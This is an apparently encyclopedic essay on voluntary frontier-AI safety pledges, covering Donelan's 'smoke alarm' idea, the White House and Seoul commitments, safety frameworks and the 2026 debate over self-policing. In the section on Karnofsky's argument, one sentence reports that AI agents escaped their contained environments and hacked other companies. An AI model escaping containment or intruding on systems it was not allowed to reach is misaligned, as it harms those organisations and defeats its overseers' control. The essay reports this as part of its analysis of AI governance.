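# Voluntary Company Commitments and the "Smoke Alarm" Idea in Frontier AI Governance

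## The smoke alarm idea and the pledges companies made

In AI governance, a voluntary commitment or pledge is a public promise a company makes about its own conduct that no law requires. Since 2023, governments have relied largely on such pledges to deal with severe risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the systems companies build on them. The risks include help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and the loss of human control over the systems. The arrangement is a kind of self-regulation, in which an industry sets and polices its own rules, though governments often asked for these pledges. Companies also face the threat of regulation, meaning that governments may impose rules if voluntary conduct disappoints. Critics suspect that some of the pledges are safety washing, which improves a company's image without changing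 its conduct.

The comparison with a smoke alarm comes from Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary. In September 2023 she spoke at Bletchley Park, where Britain was about to host an international AI Safety Summit, and laid out what she wanted from the meeting. As the Guernsey Press reported in *Tech Secretary hoping for agreement over AI safety ‘smoke alarm’ at summit* (2023), she hoped for an agreement across nations, even a treaty. The world needed "almost a smoke alarm", she explained. Companies should be "searching for the risks" and should also "have a response to the risk", and everyone else should know "at what level that responded and how they respond". The grammar slips, as it does in speech, but the sense is clear enough and it has four parts:

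1. Search: the company looks for dangers in its models.
2. Response: the company has something ready to do about a danger it finds.
3. Known trigger: outsiders know what level of danger sets off the response.
4. Known manner of response: outsiders know what the company will then do.

A company could search for dangers and respond to them entirely in private. Unless the public and governments know what triggers a response and how the company will respond, they cannot tell a careful company from a careless one until something goes wrong. The smoke alarm metaphor is also inexact. A household alarm detects smoke and makes a noise, and somebody else puts the fire out. Donelan wanted the company to both detect the danger and deal with it. In her sentence, she asked that outsiders know the trigger level and the manner of response in advance, but not that anyone be told when a model reaches that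 level.

### Responsible capability scaling

The British government's formal name for the smoke alarm idea was responsible capability scaling, under which a developer decides in advance what it will do as its models become more capable. Donelan called it "a kind of smoke alarm for AI developers" in the Commons on 9 November 2023, a week after the summit, according to the debate record in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023).

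By then, leading companies had published their safety policies, which Donelan had requested in September. They did so on 27 October. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology explained in *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023) that a company following the new approach would decide in advance which risks to monitor, whom to notify if it found them, and at what level of dangerous capability to slow down or pause. Donelan's September sentence had not mentioned notification.

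The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published the same day, is a guide to what a good policy might contain. It covers nine processes, six of which repeated promises that many companies had already made in Washington that July. Responsible capability scaling, the process that most resembles an alarm, was not one of the six and added to what companies had promised before.

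Under this heading, the government described seven practices, roughly as follows. The company assesses a model's risks before developing and deploying it, and keeps monitoring them afterwards. It sets thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk that require a response. It attaches safeguards to each threshold, meaning measures that lower risk, such as tighter security, refusal of dangerous requests or restricted access, and assesses the risk that remains once they are in place. It adapts the safeguards to each stage of use, starting with internal deployment, which is the company's own use of a model, often before or without a public release. It prepares to pause training or restrict access if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready, for instance by warning customers in advance that access may shrink. It shares details with governments and other AI companies. It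 puts named people in charge and lets outsiders check whether it does what it claims, for example through an external audit.

Two of the details officials proposed are more demanding than anything companies later signed. First, officials wanted thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met one. They also suggested buffers, which are lower thresholds that trigger early action so that a model does not pass the dangerous level between tests. Second, a company should notify the relevant authorities when a model meets a threshold, and again before deployment, once it has applied the safeguards and reassessed the risk. This notice comes close to the alarm sound that the companies' pledges lack.

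Officials conceded that the science of testing was too young for anyone to write tests that would reliably catch every risk, and said companies should therefore also weigh forecasts and unexpected findings. They added that the government was neither suggesting nor mandating any particular combination of practices. A company could adopt none of the practices in the guide without breaking a promise.

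### The White House commitments of July 2023

The promises made in Washington were firmer in form and narrower in content. Seven companies made them at first, and the number later grew to sixteen. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, has eight commitments:

1. to test models by red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack a model to find out what harm it can do;
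2. to work towards sharing information about risks with other companies and governments;
3. to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since whoever copies them has the model;
4. to reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. to help users tell when sound or pictures are AI-generated, by watermarks or records of origin;
6. to report publicly on what models can do, where they fail and which uses suit them;
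7. to give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. to build AI that helps with great problems such as cancer and climate change.

The red-teaming commitment describes the search for risks well and is quite specific about what to look for. The companies agreed to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, the effects of letting a model use tools or control physical systems, and whether a model can copy itself. They also agreed to draw on independent experts for every major public release within scope.

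The commitments require very little of a company once it has tested its model. None of the eight contains a threshold or obliges a company to delay or withhold a model. The commitments to protect model weights and reward people for finding weaknesses apply whatever the tests show. A company could therefore discover that its model gave real help with a pathogen, publish the finding as far as it judged responsible, and release the model anyway without breaking any of the eight. This would seem inconsistent with the preamble, in which the White House describes a duty to make sure products are safe before the public gets them. But the preamble only sets out principles, and none of the operative commitments fully imposes that duty.

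The scope is also odd. Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others from that summer listed as examples of the frontier. It is unclear from the text whether "current" means July 2023 or changes as the industry advances. If it means July 2023, nearly every leading model since then is covered. If the frontier moves, a company that only matches its rivals has no obligations under those clauses, however dangerous their models have become.

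The Biden administration described the commitments as only a first step towards binding obligations. The companies intended them to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The companies added thresholds to their own pledges ten months later, at the AI Seoul Summit, which the UK and South Korea hosted as the successor to the Bletchley summit. Sixteen organisations signed at first. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more joined later. The full text, which AGORA archived as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs,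 and the first four set out the smoke alarm.

In Paragraph I, signatories pledge to assess the risks of their frontier models across the life cycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also pledge to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate".

Under Paragraph II, signatories set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and monitor how close their models are to reaching those thresholds. They should explain how they chose them, give concrete examples of intolerable situations, and seek input from trusted parties, including home governments where appropriate. A company may define a threshold by a model's capabilities, its estimated risk, its safeguards, the setting in which it is used, or a combination of these, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has breached the threshold.

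Under Paragraph III, each company describes how it will find and apply safeguards that keep the risk within its thresholds, such as changing how the system behaves and securing unreleased weights.

Paragraph IV contains the strongest promise in either text. Signatories commit to set out explicit processes for a model that meets or exceeds a threshold, and to continue developing and deploying it only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold. Because it covers development, this promise applies to training as well as release, which no White House commitment does.

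Under paragraph IV, the company chooses the threshold, runs the tests, decides whether its safeguards are adequate and estimates the risk that remains. A company under commercial pressure can comply fully by judging that risk acceptable, and nothing in the text gives anyone else the power to overrule it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) is therefore too generous in praising the paragraph as a strong pre-commitment which ensures that preventing an emergency takes precedence over the commercial pressure to deploy. The paragraph does put the company on record. If the company publicly sets a threshold and then releases a model above it, outsiders can cite the published commitment.

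In the last four paragraphs of the commitments, signatories promise to keep investing in their ability to carry out the first four (V) and to assign roles and resources for doing so (VI). They also promise public transparency, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should share fuller details with trusted parties such as their home governments, as appropriate (VII). They must also explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing the risks and the company's adherence (VIII), though a company can meet this duty by explaining that no outsider takes part. Britain had suggested that companies inform the authorities each time a model meets a threshold, but the commitments don't make this a separate duty. Later proposals go well beyond paragraph VIII. They would place an embedded evaluator in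 each company, meaning an outside tester with continuing access to the company's work and not only to a finished model.

The preamble also lets signatories change their approach as the science develops, as long as they publish the change and their reasons. This means they can revise their thresholds.

According to the UK Government, 27 nations also agreed at Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds, including for when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. With shared thresholds, individual companies would not have chosen the level themselves. The companies did not wait for these thresholds, and their commitments left each signatory to set its own.

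### What a safety framework contains

The signatories also promised to show how they had met these commitments by publishing a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. A safety framework sets out which severe risks a company tests for, what results trigger action and what action follows. Its core is the if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if a model can do X, then we will have safeguard Y in place or stop". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field, describes the usual sequence, in which a company measures what the model can do without safeguards, applies safeguards, and then analyses the remaining risk or writes a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough.

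Suppose a company called Alder worries that its models could help criminals break into corporate networks. It builds forty imitation networks, each of which would take a skilled professional about two days to break into. Every three months during training, and again before release, its staff run a capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something dangerous. They give the model good tools, switch off its refusals and count how many networks it takes over unaided. Alder sets the threshold at ten networks, with an early warning mark at four. If the model takes over more than ten, Alder promises to have two safeguards in place before release: storage that no single employee can copy the weights from, and a filter that stops at least 99 in 100 dangerous requests when outside testers attack it. If either is missing, Alder does not release the model. If the storage is missing, it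 also stops training.

In March the model takes over three networks, which triggers no action. In June it takes over six, which is past the early mark, so Alder starts work on the storage and the filter. By September it takes over thirteen. The storage is ready but the filter is not, because outside testers get one request in five past it. Alder holds the model back and works on the filter until only one request in two hundred gets through. It then releases the model with a system card, a public report on the model's test results and safeguards. The trigger and the manner of response are made known in advance so that anyone who read the entry in January could predict each of these steps from the scores alone.

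Even an entry this clear has gaps. If the staff had left the model's refusals on, it might have scored two in September and stayed below the threshold. Nobody has explained why the threshold is ten rather than five. Apart from the storage rule, the entry restricts only release, so Alder's own engineers could have used the thirteen-network model freely all autumn. The words "internal deployment" do not appear in the framework.

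Real frameworks share this structure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares several by the risks they cover and the tiers they use. Amazon's, for example, covers the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and the automation of AI research, and calls its triggers Critical Capability Thresholds. Anthropic calls its tiers AI Safety Levels. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how companies change these documents, quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which included a promise with the same form as Alder's rule on storage. If a model still in training matched the capabilities of one that already required a stricter security standard, Anthropic would pause training until it had put that standard in place and established that it was sufficient. Anthropic has since loosened its promises to pause.

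Few real entries are as exact as the invented one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which examined twelve developers' documents, found the commitments so vague that readers could hardly predict a company's decisions or determine afterwards whether it had kept its word. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) found that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification. Because the thresholds are often impossible to compare or audit, two companies can claim to honour similar commitments while releasing models on quite different terms. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) gives a more positive account, reporting that companies are moving from principles towards specific requirements in research, testing and deployment. That may be the right direction, but a threshold that outsiders cannot check does not give them a known trigger,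 and the two critical studies have the better evidence on that point.

### How many companies have published one

The latest full count is in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a public index kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. As of December 2025, twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR did not count the other two among the twelve: IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives a similar figure of at least twelve companies, but includes frameworks that companies had only announced.

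The gaps at Mistral and Zhipu lasted into 2026. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assessed nine companies, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had no published framework, and it urged Mistral to publish a full one. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published framework either. Neither is on METR's list of signatories, so *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* overstates adoption of the Seoul commitments when it says all the frontier companies adopted them. Because the index covers only nine companies, it cannot be used to update METR's total for the rest.

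Companies also revise their policies after publishing them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from the first in September 2023 to version 3.4 in 2026, and five of them date from 2026. Anyone who wants to hold a company to its framework has to know which version was in force at the time.

Governments have kept asking companies for voluntary pledges, most recently in the White House Accord of September 2026, but the two sets from 2023 and 2024 remain the fullest statements of what companies said they would do. The table compares both sets, along with the British menu, against Donelan's four parts.

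| Text | Search | Response | Known trigger | Known manner of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Yes: red-teaming by insiders and outsiders for major releases | Partly: standing measures such as security for weights, none tied to a test result | No | No |
| UK responsible capability scaling, October 2023 (a menu, not a pledge) | Yes: before development, before deployment and afterwards | Yes: safeguards chosen in advance, with preparations to pause | Yes: thresholds on which several observers could agree | Yes: steps set in advance, with notice to the authorities |
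| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Yes: across the life cycle, during training "as appropriate" | Yes: safeguards, and no development or deployment if they cannot keep risk below the threshold | Yes, but each company picks its own level | Mostly: a published process, with exceptions for secrecy and no separate duty to report a breach |

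## The case for relying on company pledges

Defenders of company pledges disagree about what pledges are for, though few claim that the texts are strong. Some see them as a step towards law: companies try out safety practices, lawmakers see which ones work, and binding rules follow. Others think self-policing can last, backed by ordinary criminal law. People often confuse the two positions because supporters of both currently advise against legislating yet. But those who expect law to follow have to show that pledges give lawmakers something they can use, whereas the case for lasting self-policing requires evidence that companies will keep restraining themselves when no law is coming.

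### Pledges as a step towards law

In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Peter Wildeford argued that pledges are a better place to start than critics suppose. He wrote it in February 2025 from the Paris summit, which was the deadline for the safety frameworks promised at Seoul. He says good rules are hard to write in advance because researchers have not yet studied the harms well and the technologies for preventing them are new. A rule that blocks a small immediate harm may also block something much more valuable. He thinks this has arguably happened with driverless cars, which are probably already safer than human drivers but are reaching the roads slowly because they have to meet such high standards. He also points to the National Environmental Policy Act as a warning. The act requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions.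 A full review sometimes takes more than four or five years, and lawsuits add to the delay, which holds up clean-energy projects among others.

These examples show that a well-meant law can do harm for a long time. They are weaker evidence that pledges are the best way to begin, because the problems Wildeford describes with environmental review are slow procedure and litigation, not scientific ignorance. Lawmakers would need to know a great deal about AI to set the test score at which a company must withhold a model, but far less to make companies publish their safety frameworks and report accidents. Ignorance is therefore a good reason to delay detailed technical rules, but not reporting duties.

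The argument also holds only if society can safely wait, an objection Wildeford raises himself. Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after the Austin Dam collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people. A society can learn this way only from disasters it survives, and AI may advance too fast for the usual path from voluntary practice to regulation. He answers that governments should build the expertise to judge AI risks and be ready to step in earlier than usual, even if some of the trade-offs turn out badly. This concedes part of the argument, because a government that steps in early will be writing rules with much of the ignorance he warned about.

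Pledges might reduce that ignorance. Wildeford describes a sequence that starts when one company writes an internal policy, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Governments and companies then agree on broad, non-binding goals, as they did at the White House and in Seoul. Companies work out how to meet the goals, and the practices that work become the industry norm. If too few companies follow the norm, or it proves inadequate, legislators can write it into law and add requirements that nobody volunteered for. Wildeford says aviation took this route. Courts can also use an industry norm when deciding whether a company was negligent.

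While commitments are voluntary, companies can find out which tests for dangerous capabilities are informative before a regulator writes one into law. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 on the policies behind if-then commitments, described such tests in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. His example is the danger that a model could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The ideal test would recruit determined people with no relevant expertise, give half of them the model, and see which group managed to build and release a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers need substitutes. They can have volunteers attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps. They can have a human expert play the role of a future model in a chat, then turn the transcripts into quick automated questions. Or they can quiz the model on chemistry and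 biology, which is easier but much further from the real danger. Karnofsky thought the practices might be ready for formal standards in about two years, which would be roughly now, and that policymakers could then base regulations on whatever had proved practical.

A trial of this kind helps lawmakers only if they can interpret the results, and companies' thresholds are so hard to compare that lawmakers would not learn much from a dozen private experiments. The companies in the trial are also volunteers, so their experience may be a poor guide to how a reluctant company would behave under the same rule. Karnofsky replies that people should treat the early commitments as prototypes. He expects many current tests to look ill-conceived after another year or two, and he wants outside audits and formal industry standards to come before regulation. He also thinks the commitments help companies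 plan for safeguards they know they will need. Anthropic, for example, said several of its teams had to increase hiring greatly to have a reasonable chance of preparing its stricter safeguards in time. This is the company's own account, but the effect is more tangible than that of most pledges.

Wildeford's third argument is that public promises give outsiders a standard to hold a company to. A company that makes a pledge knows that governments and the public are watching and that backsliding could bring outrage or legislation. In his view, this implicit threat helps make self-regulation more than a "fig leaf". A published framework also lets people who worry about AI see where each company stands and press it to do more.

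Relying on pledges works only if outsiders notice when a company breaks its word and can penalize it for doing so. Wildeford admits that a company can withdraw a pledge at any time and may face no consequences. In 2018, after staff protested against a military project, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and in 2025 it dropped the promise. Wildeford replies that pledges work only when governments and the public keep watch, and he urges them to do so. This is true, but it leaves most of the work to them. A pledge is useful to a senator or journalist who already follows the company, but it doesn't ensure that anyone does.

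In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model, but is it enough* (Sanger, 2026), Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 White House pledges, says his colleagues recognised at the time that pledges alone would not be enough, which is why President Biden followed them with an executive order. President Trump repealed that order on the first day of his second term. Soon after the companies made the 2023 pledges, Ee and O'Brien wrote in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that it remained to be seen whether the pledges would help bring about regulation or block it.

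### Agreement between people with different forecasts

Karnofsky's most distinctive argument is that if-then commitments have political appeal even when people disagree sharply about how soon AI will become dangerous. A rule that restricts today's models seems urgent to people who expect danger soon and pointless to those who don't. An if-then commitment doesn't require them to agree on when the "if" will happen. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, he calls it an appealing compromise between people who expect a dangerous capability very soon and people who expect it in the distant future or never.

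His worked example shows how precise the "if" can be. It concerns a person with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep expertise. The condition is met if a model's advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The company may then deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice, and store it only where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the weights. If it cannot do both, it should neither deploy nor keep the model.

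Suppose the tests cost $5 million and the safeguards, if needed, cost $200 million. A sceptic who puts the chance of needing the safeguards at 1% expects the commitment to cost $7 million. Someone who puts the chance at 90% expects it to cost $185 million, but also expects it to prevent a catastrophe. Both might sign because each thinks the cost is reasonable, even though they still disagree about how likely the safeguards are to be needed.

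But the sceptic signed because the commitment looked unlikely to cost much. Keeping it will be expensive if the capability does arrive, because the company must then find the $200 million and perhaps delay a profitable product. The two sides also need a test they both trust, or they will argue about the test result instead of the forecast. A model might fail a test because it needed better prompting or more tools, or pass because it had memorised similar problems. Karnofsky concedes that it will probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous capability completely. People who think the danger is huge and close may therefore never find the approach cautious enough.

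He has a reasonable answer on the accuracy of tests. Companies can give skilled testers the time and resources to get the best performance out of a model, and they can leave a buffer, as the British guide also suggested. Even if a forecast is wrong, the effort may not be wasted, because strong security for model weights helps against many different threats. He largely agrees with the critics about the commercial cost of keeping the promise. He writes that nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that in the end governments should regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves. He explains how people can reach an agreement, but he relies on law to enforce it.

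When Karnofsky wrote, he thought the best models were still far from the dangers he described. By the summer of 2026, according to Sanger, AI agents had escaped the closed environments meant to contain them and hacked into other companies. Once a danger has appeared, people have less need for a formula that lets them avoid arguing about when it will arrive, and the important question is whether companies keep their pledges.

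### Self-policing as the lasting arrangement

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). Trump said the companies understood "that they have to self-police", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The same day he promised that the government would not limit AI's development. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who was at the White House with him, has been more guarded. He called the meeting a first step and said Congress would keep deliberating, but he did not commit to any legislation. Trump comes closer to treating self-policing as permanent, while Johnson mostly gives reasons for leaving the companies in charge for now, though he attaches no end date to any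 of them. Together they have made the main public case for an arrangement not backed by law.

Trump's chief reason for relying on company pledges is that the companies have so much to lose. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake", he said after the signing (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He added that they would not let that happen, according to a German report, inSüdthüringen's *Trump*. He could have cited OpenAI's decision the day before, mentioned in The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026), to cancel the release of a new model because it had not met safety standards in internal testing. No US law obliged OpenAI to do so, but it cancelled the release anyway, as one would expect if Trump is right.

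A company's self-interest protects the public only from events that would hurt them both, and soon enough for today's executives to care. The company can lose no more than it is worth, whereas a pandemic or a large cyberattack could do far more damage to everyone else. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, raised a more immediate objection on the Senate floor. He asked whether companies heading for the biggest stock-market flotations in history would really regulate themselves when they could maximise their value.

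Trump said the companies would police each other, which is a better reason to trust them than the one he gave when a reporter asked why anyone should: "Because they're outstanding people." Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, compared this to "grading each other's homework", which he thought much better than each company grading its own. Rivals have the expertise to spot each other's failures and a commercial motive to expose them. But they share an interest in keeping Congress calm, and a company that exposes a rival invites scrutiny of its own work. Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fall short, though Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, noted that the pact raised questions about enforcement.

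Johnson's main argument is that the people building AI know more about it than Congress does. Two weeks before the signing, he told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified than the people who are pushing this frontier" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). At the White House, he gave the examples of a House task force, which worked on AI for most of 2024 and published principles and ideas for legislation that December, and a Senate group, which produced a 31-page statement that May. He said much of this work was already obsolete because the leading companies were "so far in front" (transcript in Turton, 2026, *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump, Super Intelligence Industry*).

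Johnson is surely right that the companies know their models better than Congress does, but his conclusion follows only if Congress would have to master the technology itself. In other fields it does not. Sanger points out that pharmaceutical companies may not approve their own drugs and Boeing cannot certify its own planes as ready to fly. Congress created specialist agencies to do that work. A bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, would create a similar body for AI, a safety board in the Commerce Department that could examine new models at least 45 days before release. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked the bill on the day of the signing. He objected that it gave the board and the department too much authority and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". His objection is to how much power the experts would have, so it does not support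 Johnson's claim about expertise. Johnson's point about speed is a good reason not to write technical details into a statute, but a standing body could update its standards as models change. The Accord's signatories have agreed to bring in independent external auditors, so they evidently think some outsiders can judge their work.

Johnson also says that consensus on a law has been "elusive", in Congress and in the industry. He told CNN that the companies had "very different ideas on what the guardrails should be". On this view, a voluntary text is valuable because people will sign it. The argument is convincing if legislators disagree about what would work, but much less so if most of them want a law and a few leaders will not bring one to a vote. Warner told the Senate that he had not spoken to any member of either party who thought Congress did not need to act. He was relying only on his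 own conversations, and senators who agree that Congress must act may still disagree about how. Cruz replied that Congress should not legislate hastily and needed both parties involved, and he is working on a bill about catastrophic AI risks with a Republican and a Democratic colleague. His argument supports taking longer over a law but does not support never having one.

Both men also fear the effects of regulation. Trump told *Time* that it could put American companies out of business, as Anews' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026) reported. Johnson warned that if the United States were to "hyper-regulate" AI, "we'll lose the race to China", according to KSL's *Trump's AI meeting with tech CEOs to focus on finding balance* (2026). How strong this argument is depends on the rule. A long approval process might well slow American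 companies down, but requiring them to guard their model weights could help preserve their lead, because, as Karnofsky noted, a rival that steals the weights can run the model with few precautions. Johnson would answer that companies improve safety as they innovate, without being forced to. But he also says safety and innovation are compatible, and if they are, at least some safety rules should not make America lose the race.

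### The argument from existing law

Self-policing might seem less risky if criminal law already covers the worst outcomes. Trump told *Time* that the Department of Justice was his "guardrail", and that he had the department and the FBI to deal with companies that did "bad things".

Wildeford, who wants pledges to lead to law, still offers the best evidence for this argument. In 2024, a political consultant used AI to imitate President Biden's voice in calls that discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. No one had tested election law against such a trick, but a 1991 law already banned robocalls with prerecorded voices unless the recipient had consented. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million, and the company that transmitted the calls had to pay $1 million for failing to verify caller information properly. Wildeford argues that someone who used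 AI to make a bioweapon or launch a cyberattack would likewise be liable under laws that don't mention AI.

The New Hampshire case shows that existing law can still apply when someone commits an old offence with a new tool, although neither penalty fell on the developer of an AI model. The authorities could identify a culprit who had acted on purpose and was still around to be penalised, and the country could absorb the harm. The dangers people worry about with frontier AI often lack these features. When an AI agent breaks into another company's network without its developer's knowledge, prosecutors may struggle to find anyone who intended the crime. And if a weapon has already killed thousands of people, a conviction comes too late to protect them.

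Johnson himself made the most direct objection when he told Fox Business that there might be a role for the Justice Department "if things go awry", but that transparency and some oversight were needed before then, according to KSL. Trump answers that regulation would damage a very profitable industry, and he would rather investigate wrongdoing than restrict everyone in advance. Wildeford, more modestly, says that enforcing the law and containing the damage are separate problems, and that existing law shows only that AI is not a field where "anything goes". On that reading, criminal law is a useful backstop while better rules develop, but it cannot replace the smoke alarm, because prosecutors normally act after the harm has happened.

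Some executives who signed the Accord have not endorsed it as a finished arrangement. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a starting point for industry-wide standards, according to The Korea Times. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion", AP reported. Zuckerberg's description fits the early part of Wildeford's sequence better than it fits Trump's picture of companies policing themselves permanently, although such standards could remain the industry's own and never become law.

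## The case against relying on company pledges

Most critics of company pledges say that pledges are too weak to prevent a disaster. Some also say that pledges leave the public worse off than if the companies had promised nothing, though critics have much better evidence for the first claim. If pledges are merely weak, governments can keep them and add laws, but if they do harm, governments should stop asking for them, or at least stop presenting them as progress.

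### Companies can leave when they like

Soon after the Seoul summit, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, criticised company pledges as too weak in *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, published in its newsletter. It called safety frameworks useful as one layer of defence among several, but not worth most of the political effort of people who worry about AI. It argued that nobody can enforce a framework and that a company can violate one without serious consequences. Even well-meaning managers face pressure for profit that wears down safety practices, and a voluntary document does little to protect them from it. The center concluded that safety requirements must have the force of law, and suggested starting with the firms that design chips, make them or rent out computing power. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, so governments could learn from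 these suppliers what developers are doing.

Companies can also drift away from a promise before they drop it. Wildeford points out that in 2021, while Google's promise on weapons and surveillance still stood, the company took part in a $1.2 billion contract with Israel that suggested a turn back towards national-security work. He adds that employees who protested lost their jobs. He allows that Google may have been right to change its policy, in which case its freedom to abandon the promise was an advantage, but the company made that judgement alone.

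A reader who replied to the Center for AI Safety newsletter agreed that law would be much stronger than pledges, and that the frameworks in place at the time would probably fall short even if companies followed them perfectly. But the reader, who had experience of voluntary commitments in other industries, denied that companies can break them without consequences. A company that abandons a promise looks untrustworthy to the public, to regulators and to its own employees. It may face a claim for deceptive advertising if it used its safety practices to sell a product, and for misleading shareholders if it is publicly traded. Large organisations also find it easy to create new teams and procedures but hard to change them, so a pledge can become a routine that is difficult to drop. The reader also complained that critics who dismiss each step as soon as a company takes it leave companies little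 reason to take another.

The reply shows that the center overstated its case, though the consequences vary widely by company. Shareholder lawsuits were a risk for Google and Meta in 2024, but not for Anthropic, which was privately held. That is changing because Anthropic has been preparing to sell shares to the public, as media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* A larger gap is that nearly all these consequences fall on a company that visibly breaks or abandons its promise. Under the Seoul commitments, a company can keep its promise, judge the remaining risk acceptable and release the model without facing any of them.

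Another reader agreed that frameworks were a first step but wondered how long the second would take when the first had taken so long. More than two years later, critics were still asking for that second step. In November 2026 Canada joined a French-led declaration in which governments and AI companies promised to share more information about serious incidents. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to its contents, but he said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that "it will never work" without regulators to follow it up.

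### Promises too vague to break

A promise must be clear to be enforceable in court. Connor Martin used to negotiate agreements with companies for the US government, as deputy director of the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, he applied this test to the White House Accord of September 2026. The signatories wrote that they "believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. Martin says any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could ever show that a company had broken a promise in those terms. The word "will" appears only near the end, where the companies say they will meet regularly to establish standards.

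The pledge's key terms are also vague. Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, noted that the signatories did not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or propose a way to measure them, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Tech Policy Press had earlier found the 2023 White House commitments vague or incomplete on accountability, enforcement and timelines. The invented company Alder made a clearer pledge, because an outsider who saw its test scores could tell on any given day whether the company had kept it.

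The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reads the Accord much more favourably. Its *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* calls the companies' duties explicit and clear. It argues that because the companies made their commitments in public, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could punish those that break them. This is a serious answer to the objection that nobody can enforce a pledge, but it is hard to reconcile with the Accord's wording. Cato's summary says the companies "must" implement the controls, whereas the signatories wrote "should". To prove deception, the commission would have to show that a company's statement was false, and a company that neglects its controls may still sincerely believe it should have them.

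The signatories have since made promises that are easier to check. After a meeting on 3 December 2026, the White House said that by the end of that month they would each hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes the White House statement. These dates largely answer the complaint that the Accord had no deadlines. Outsiders should be able to tell whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it harder to judge whether its minimum standards are any good.

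### Developers who never sign

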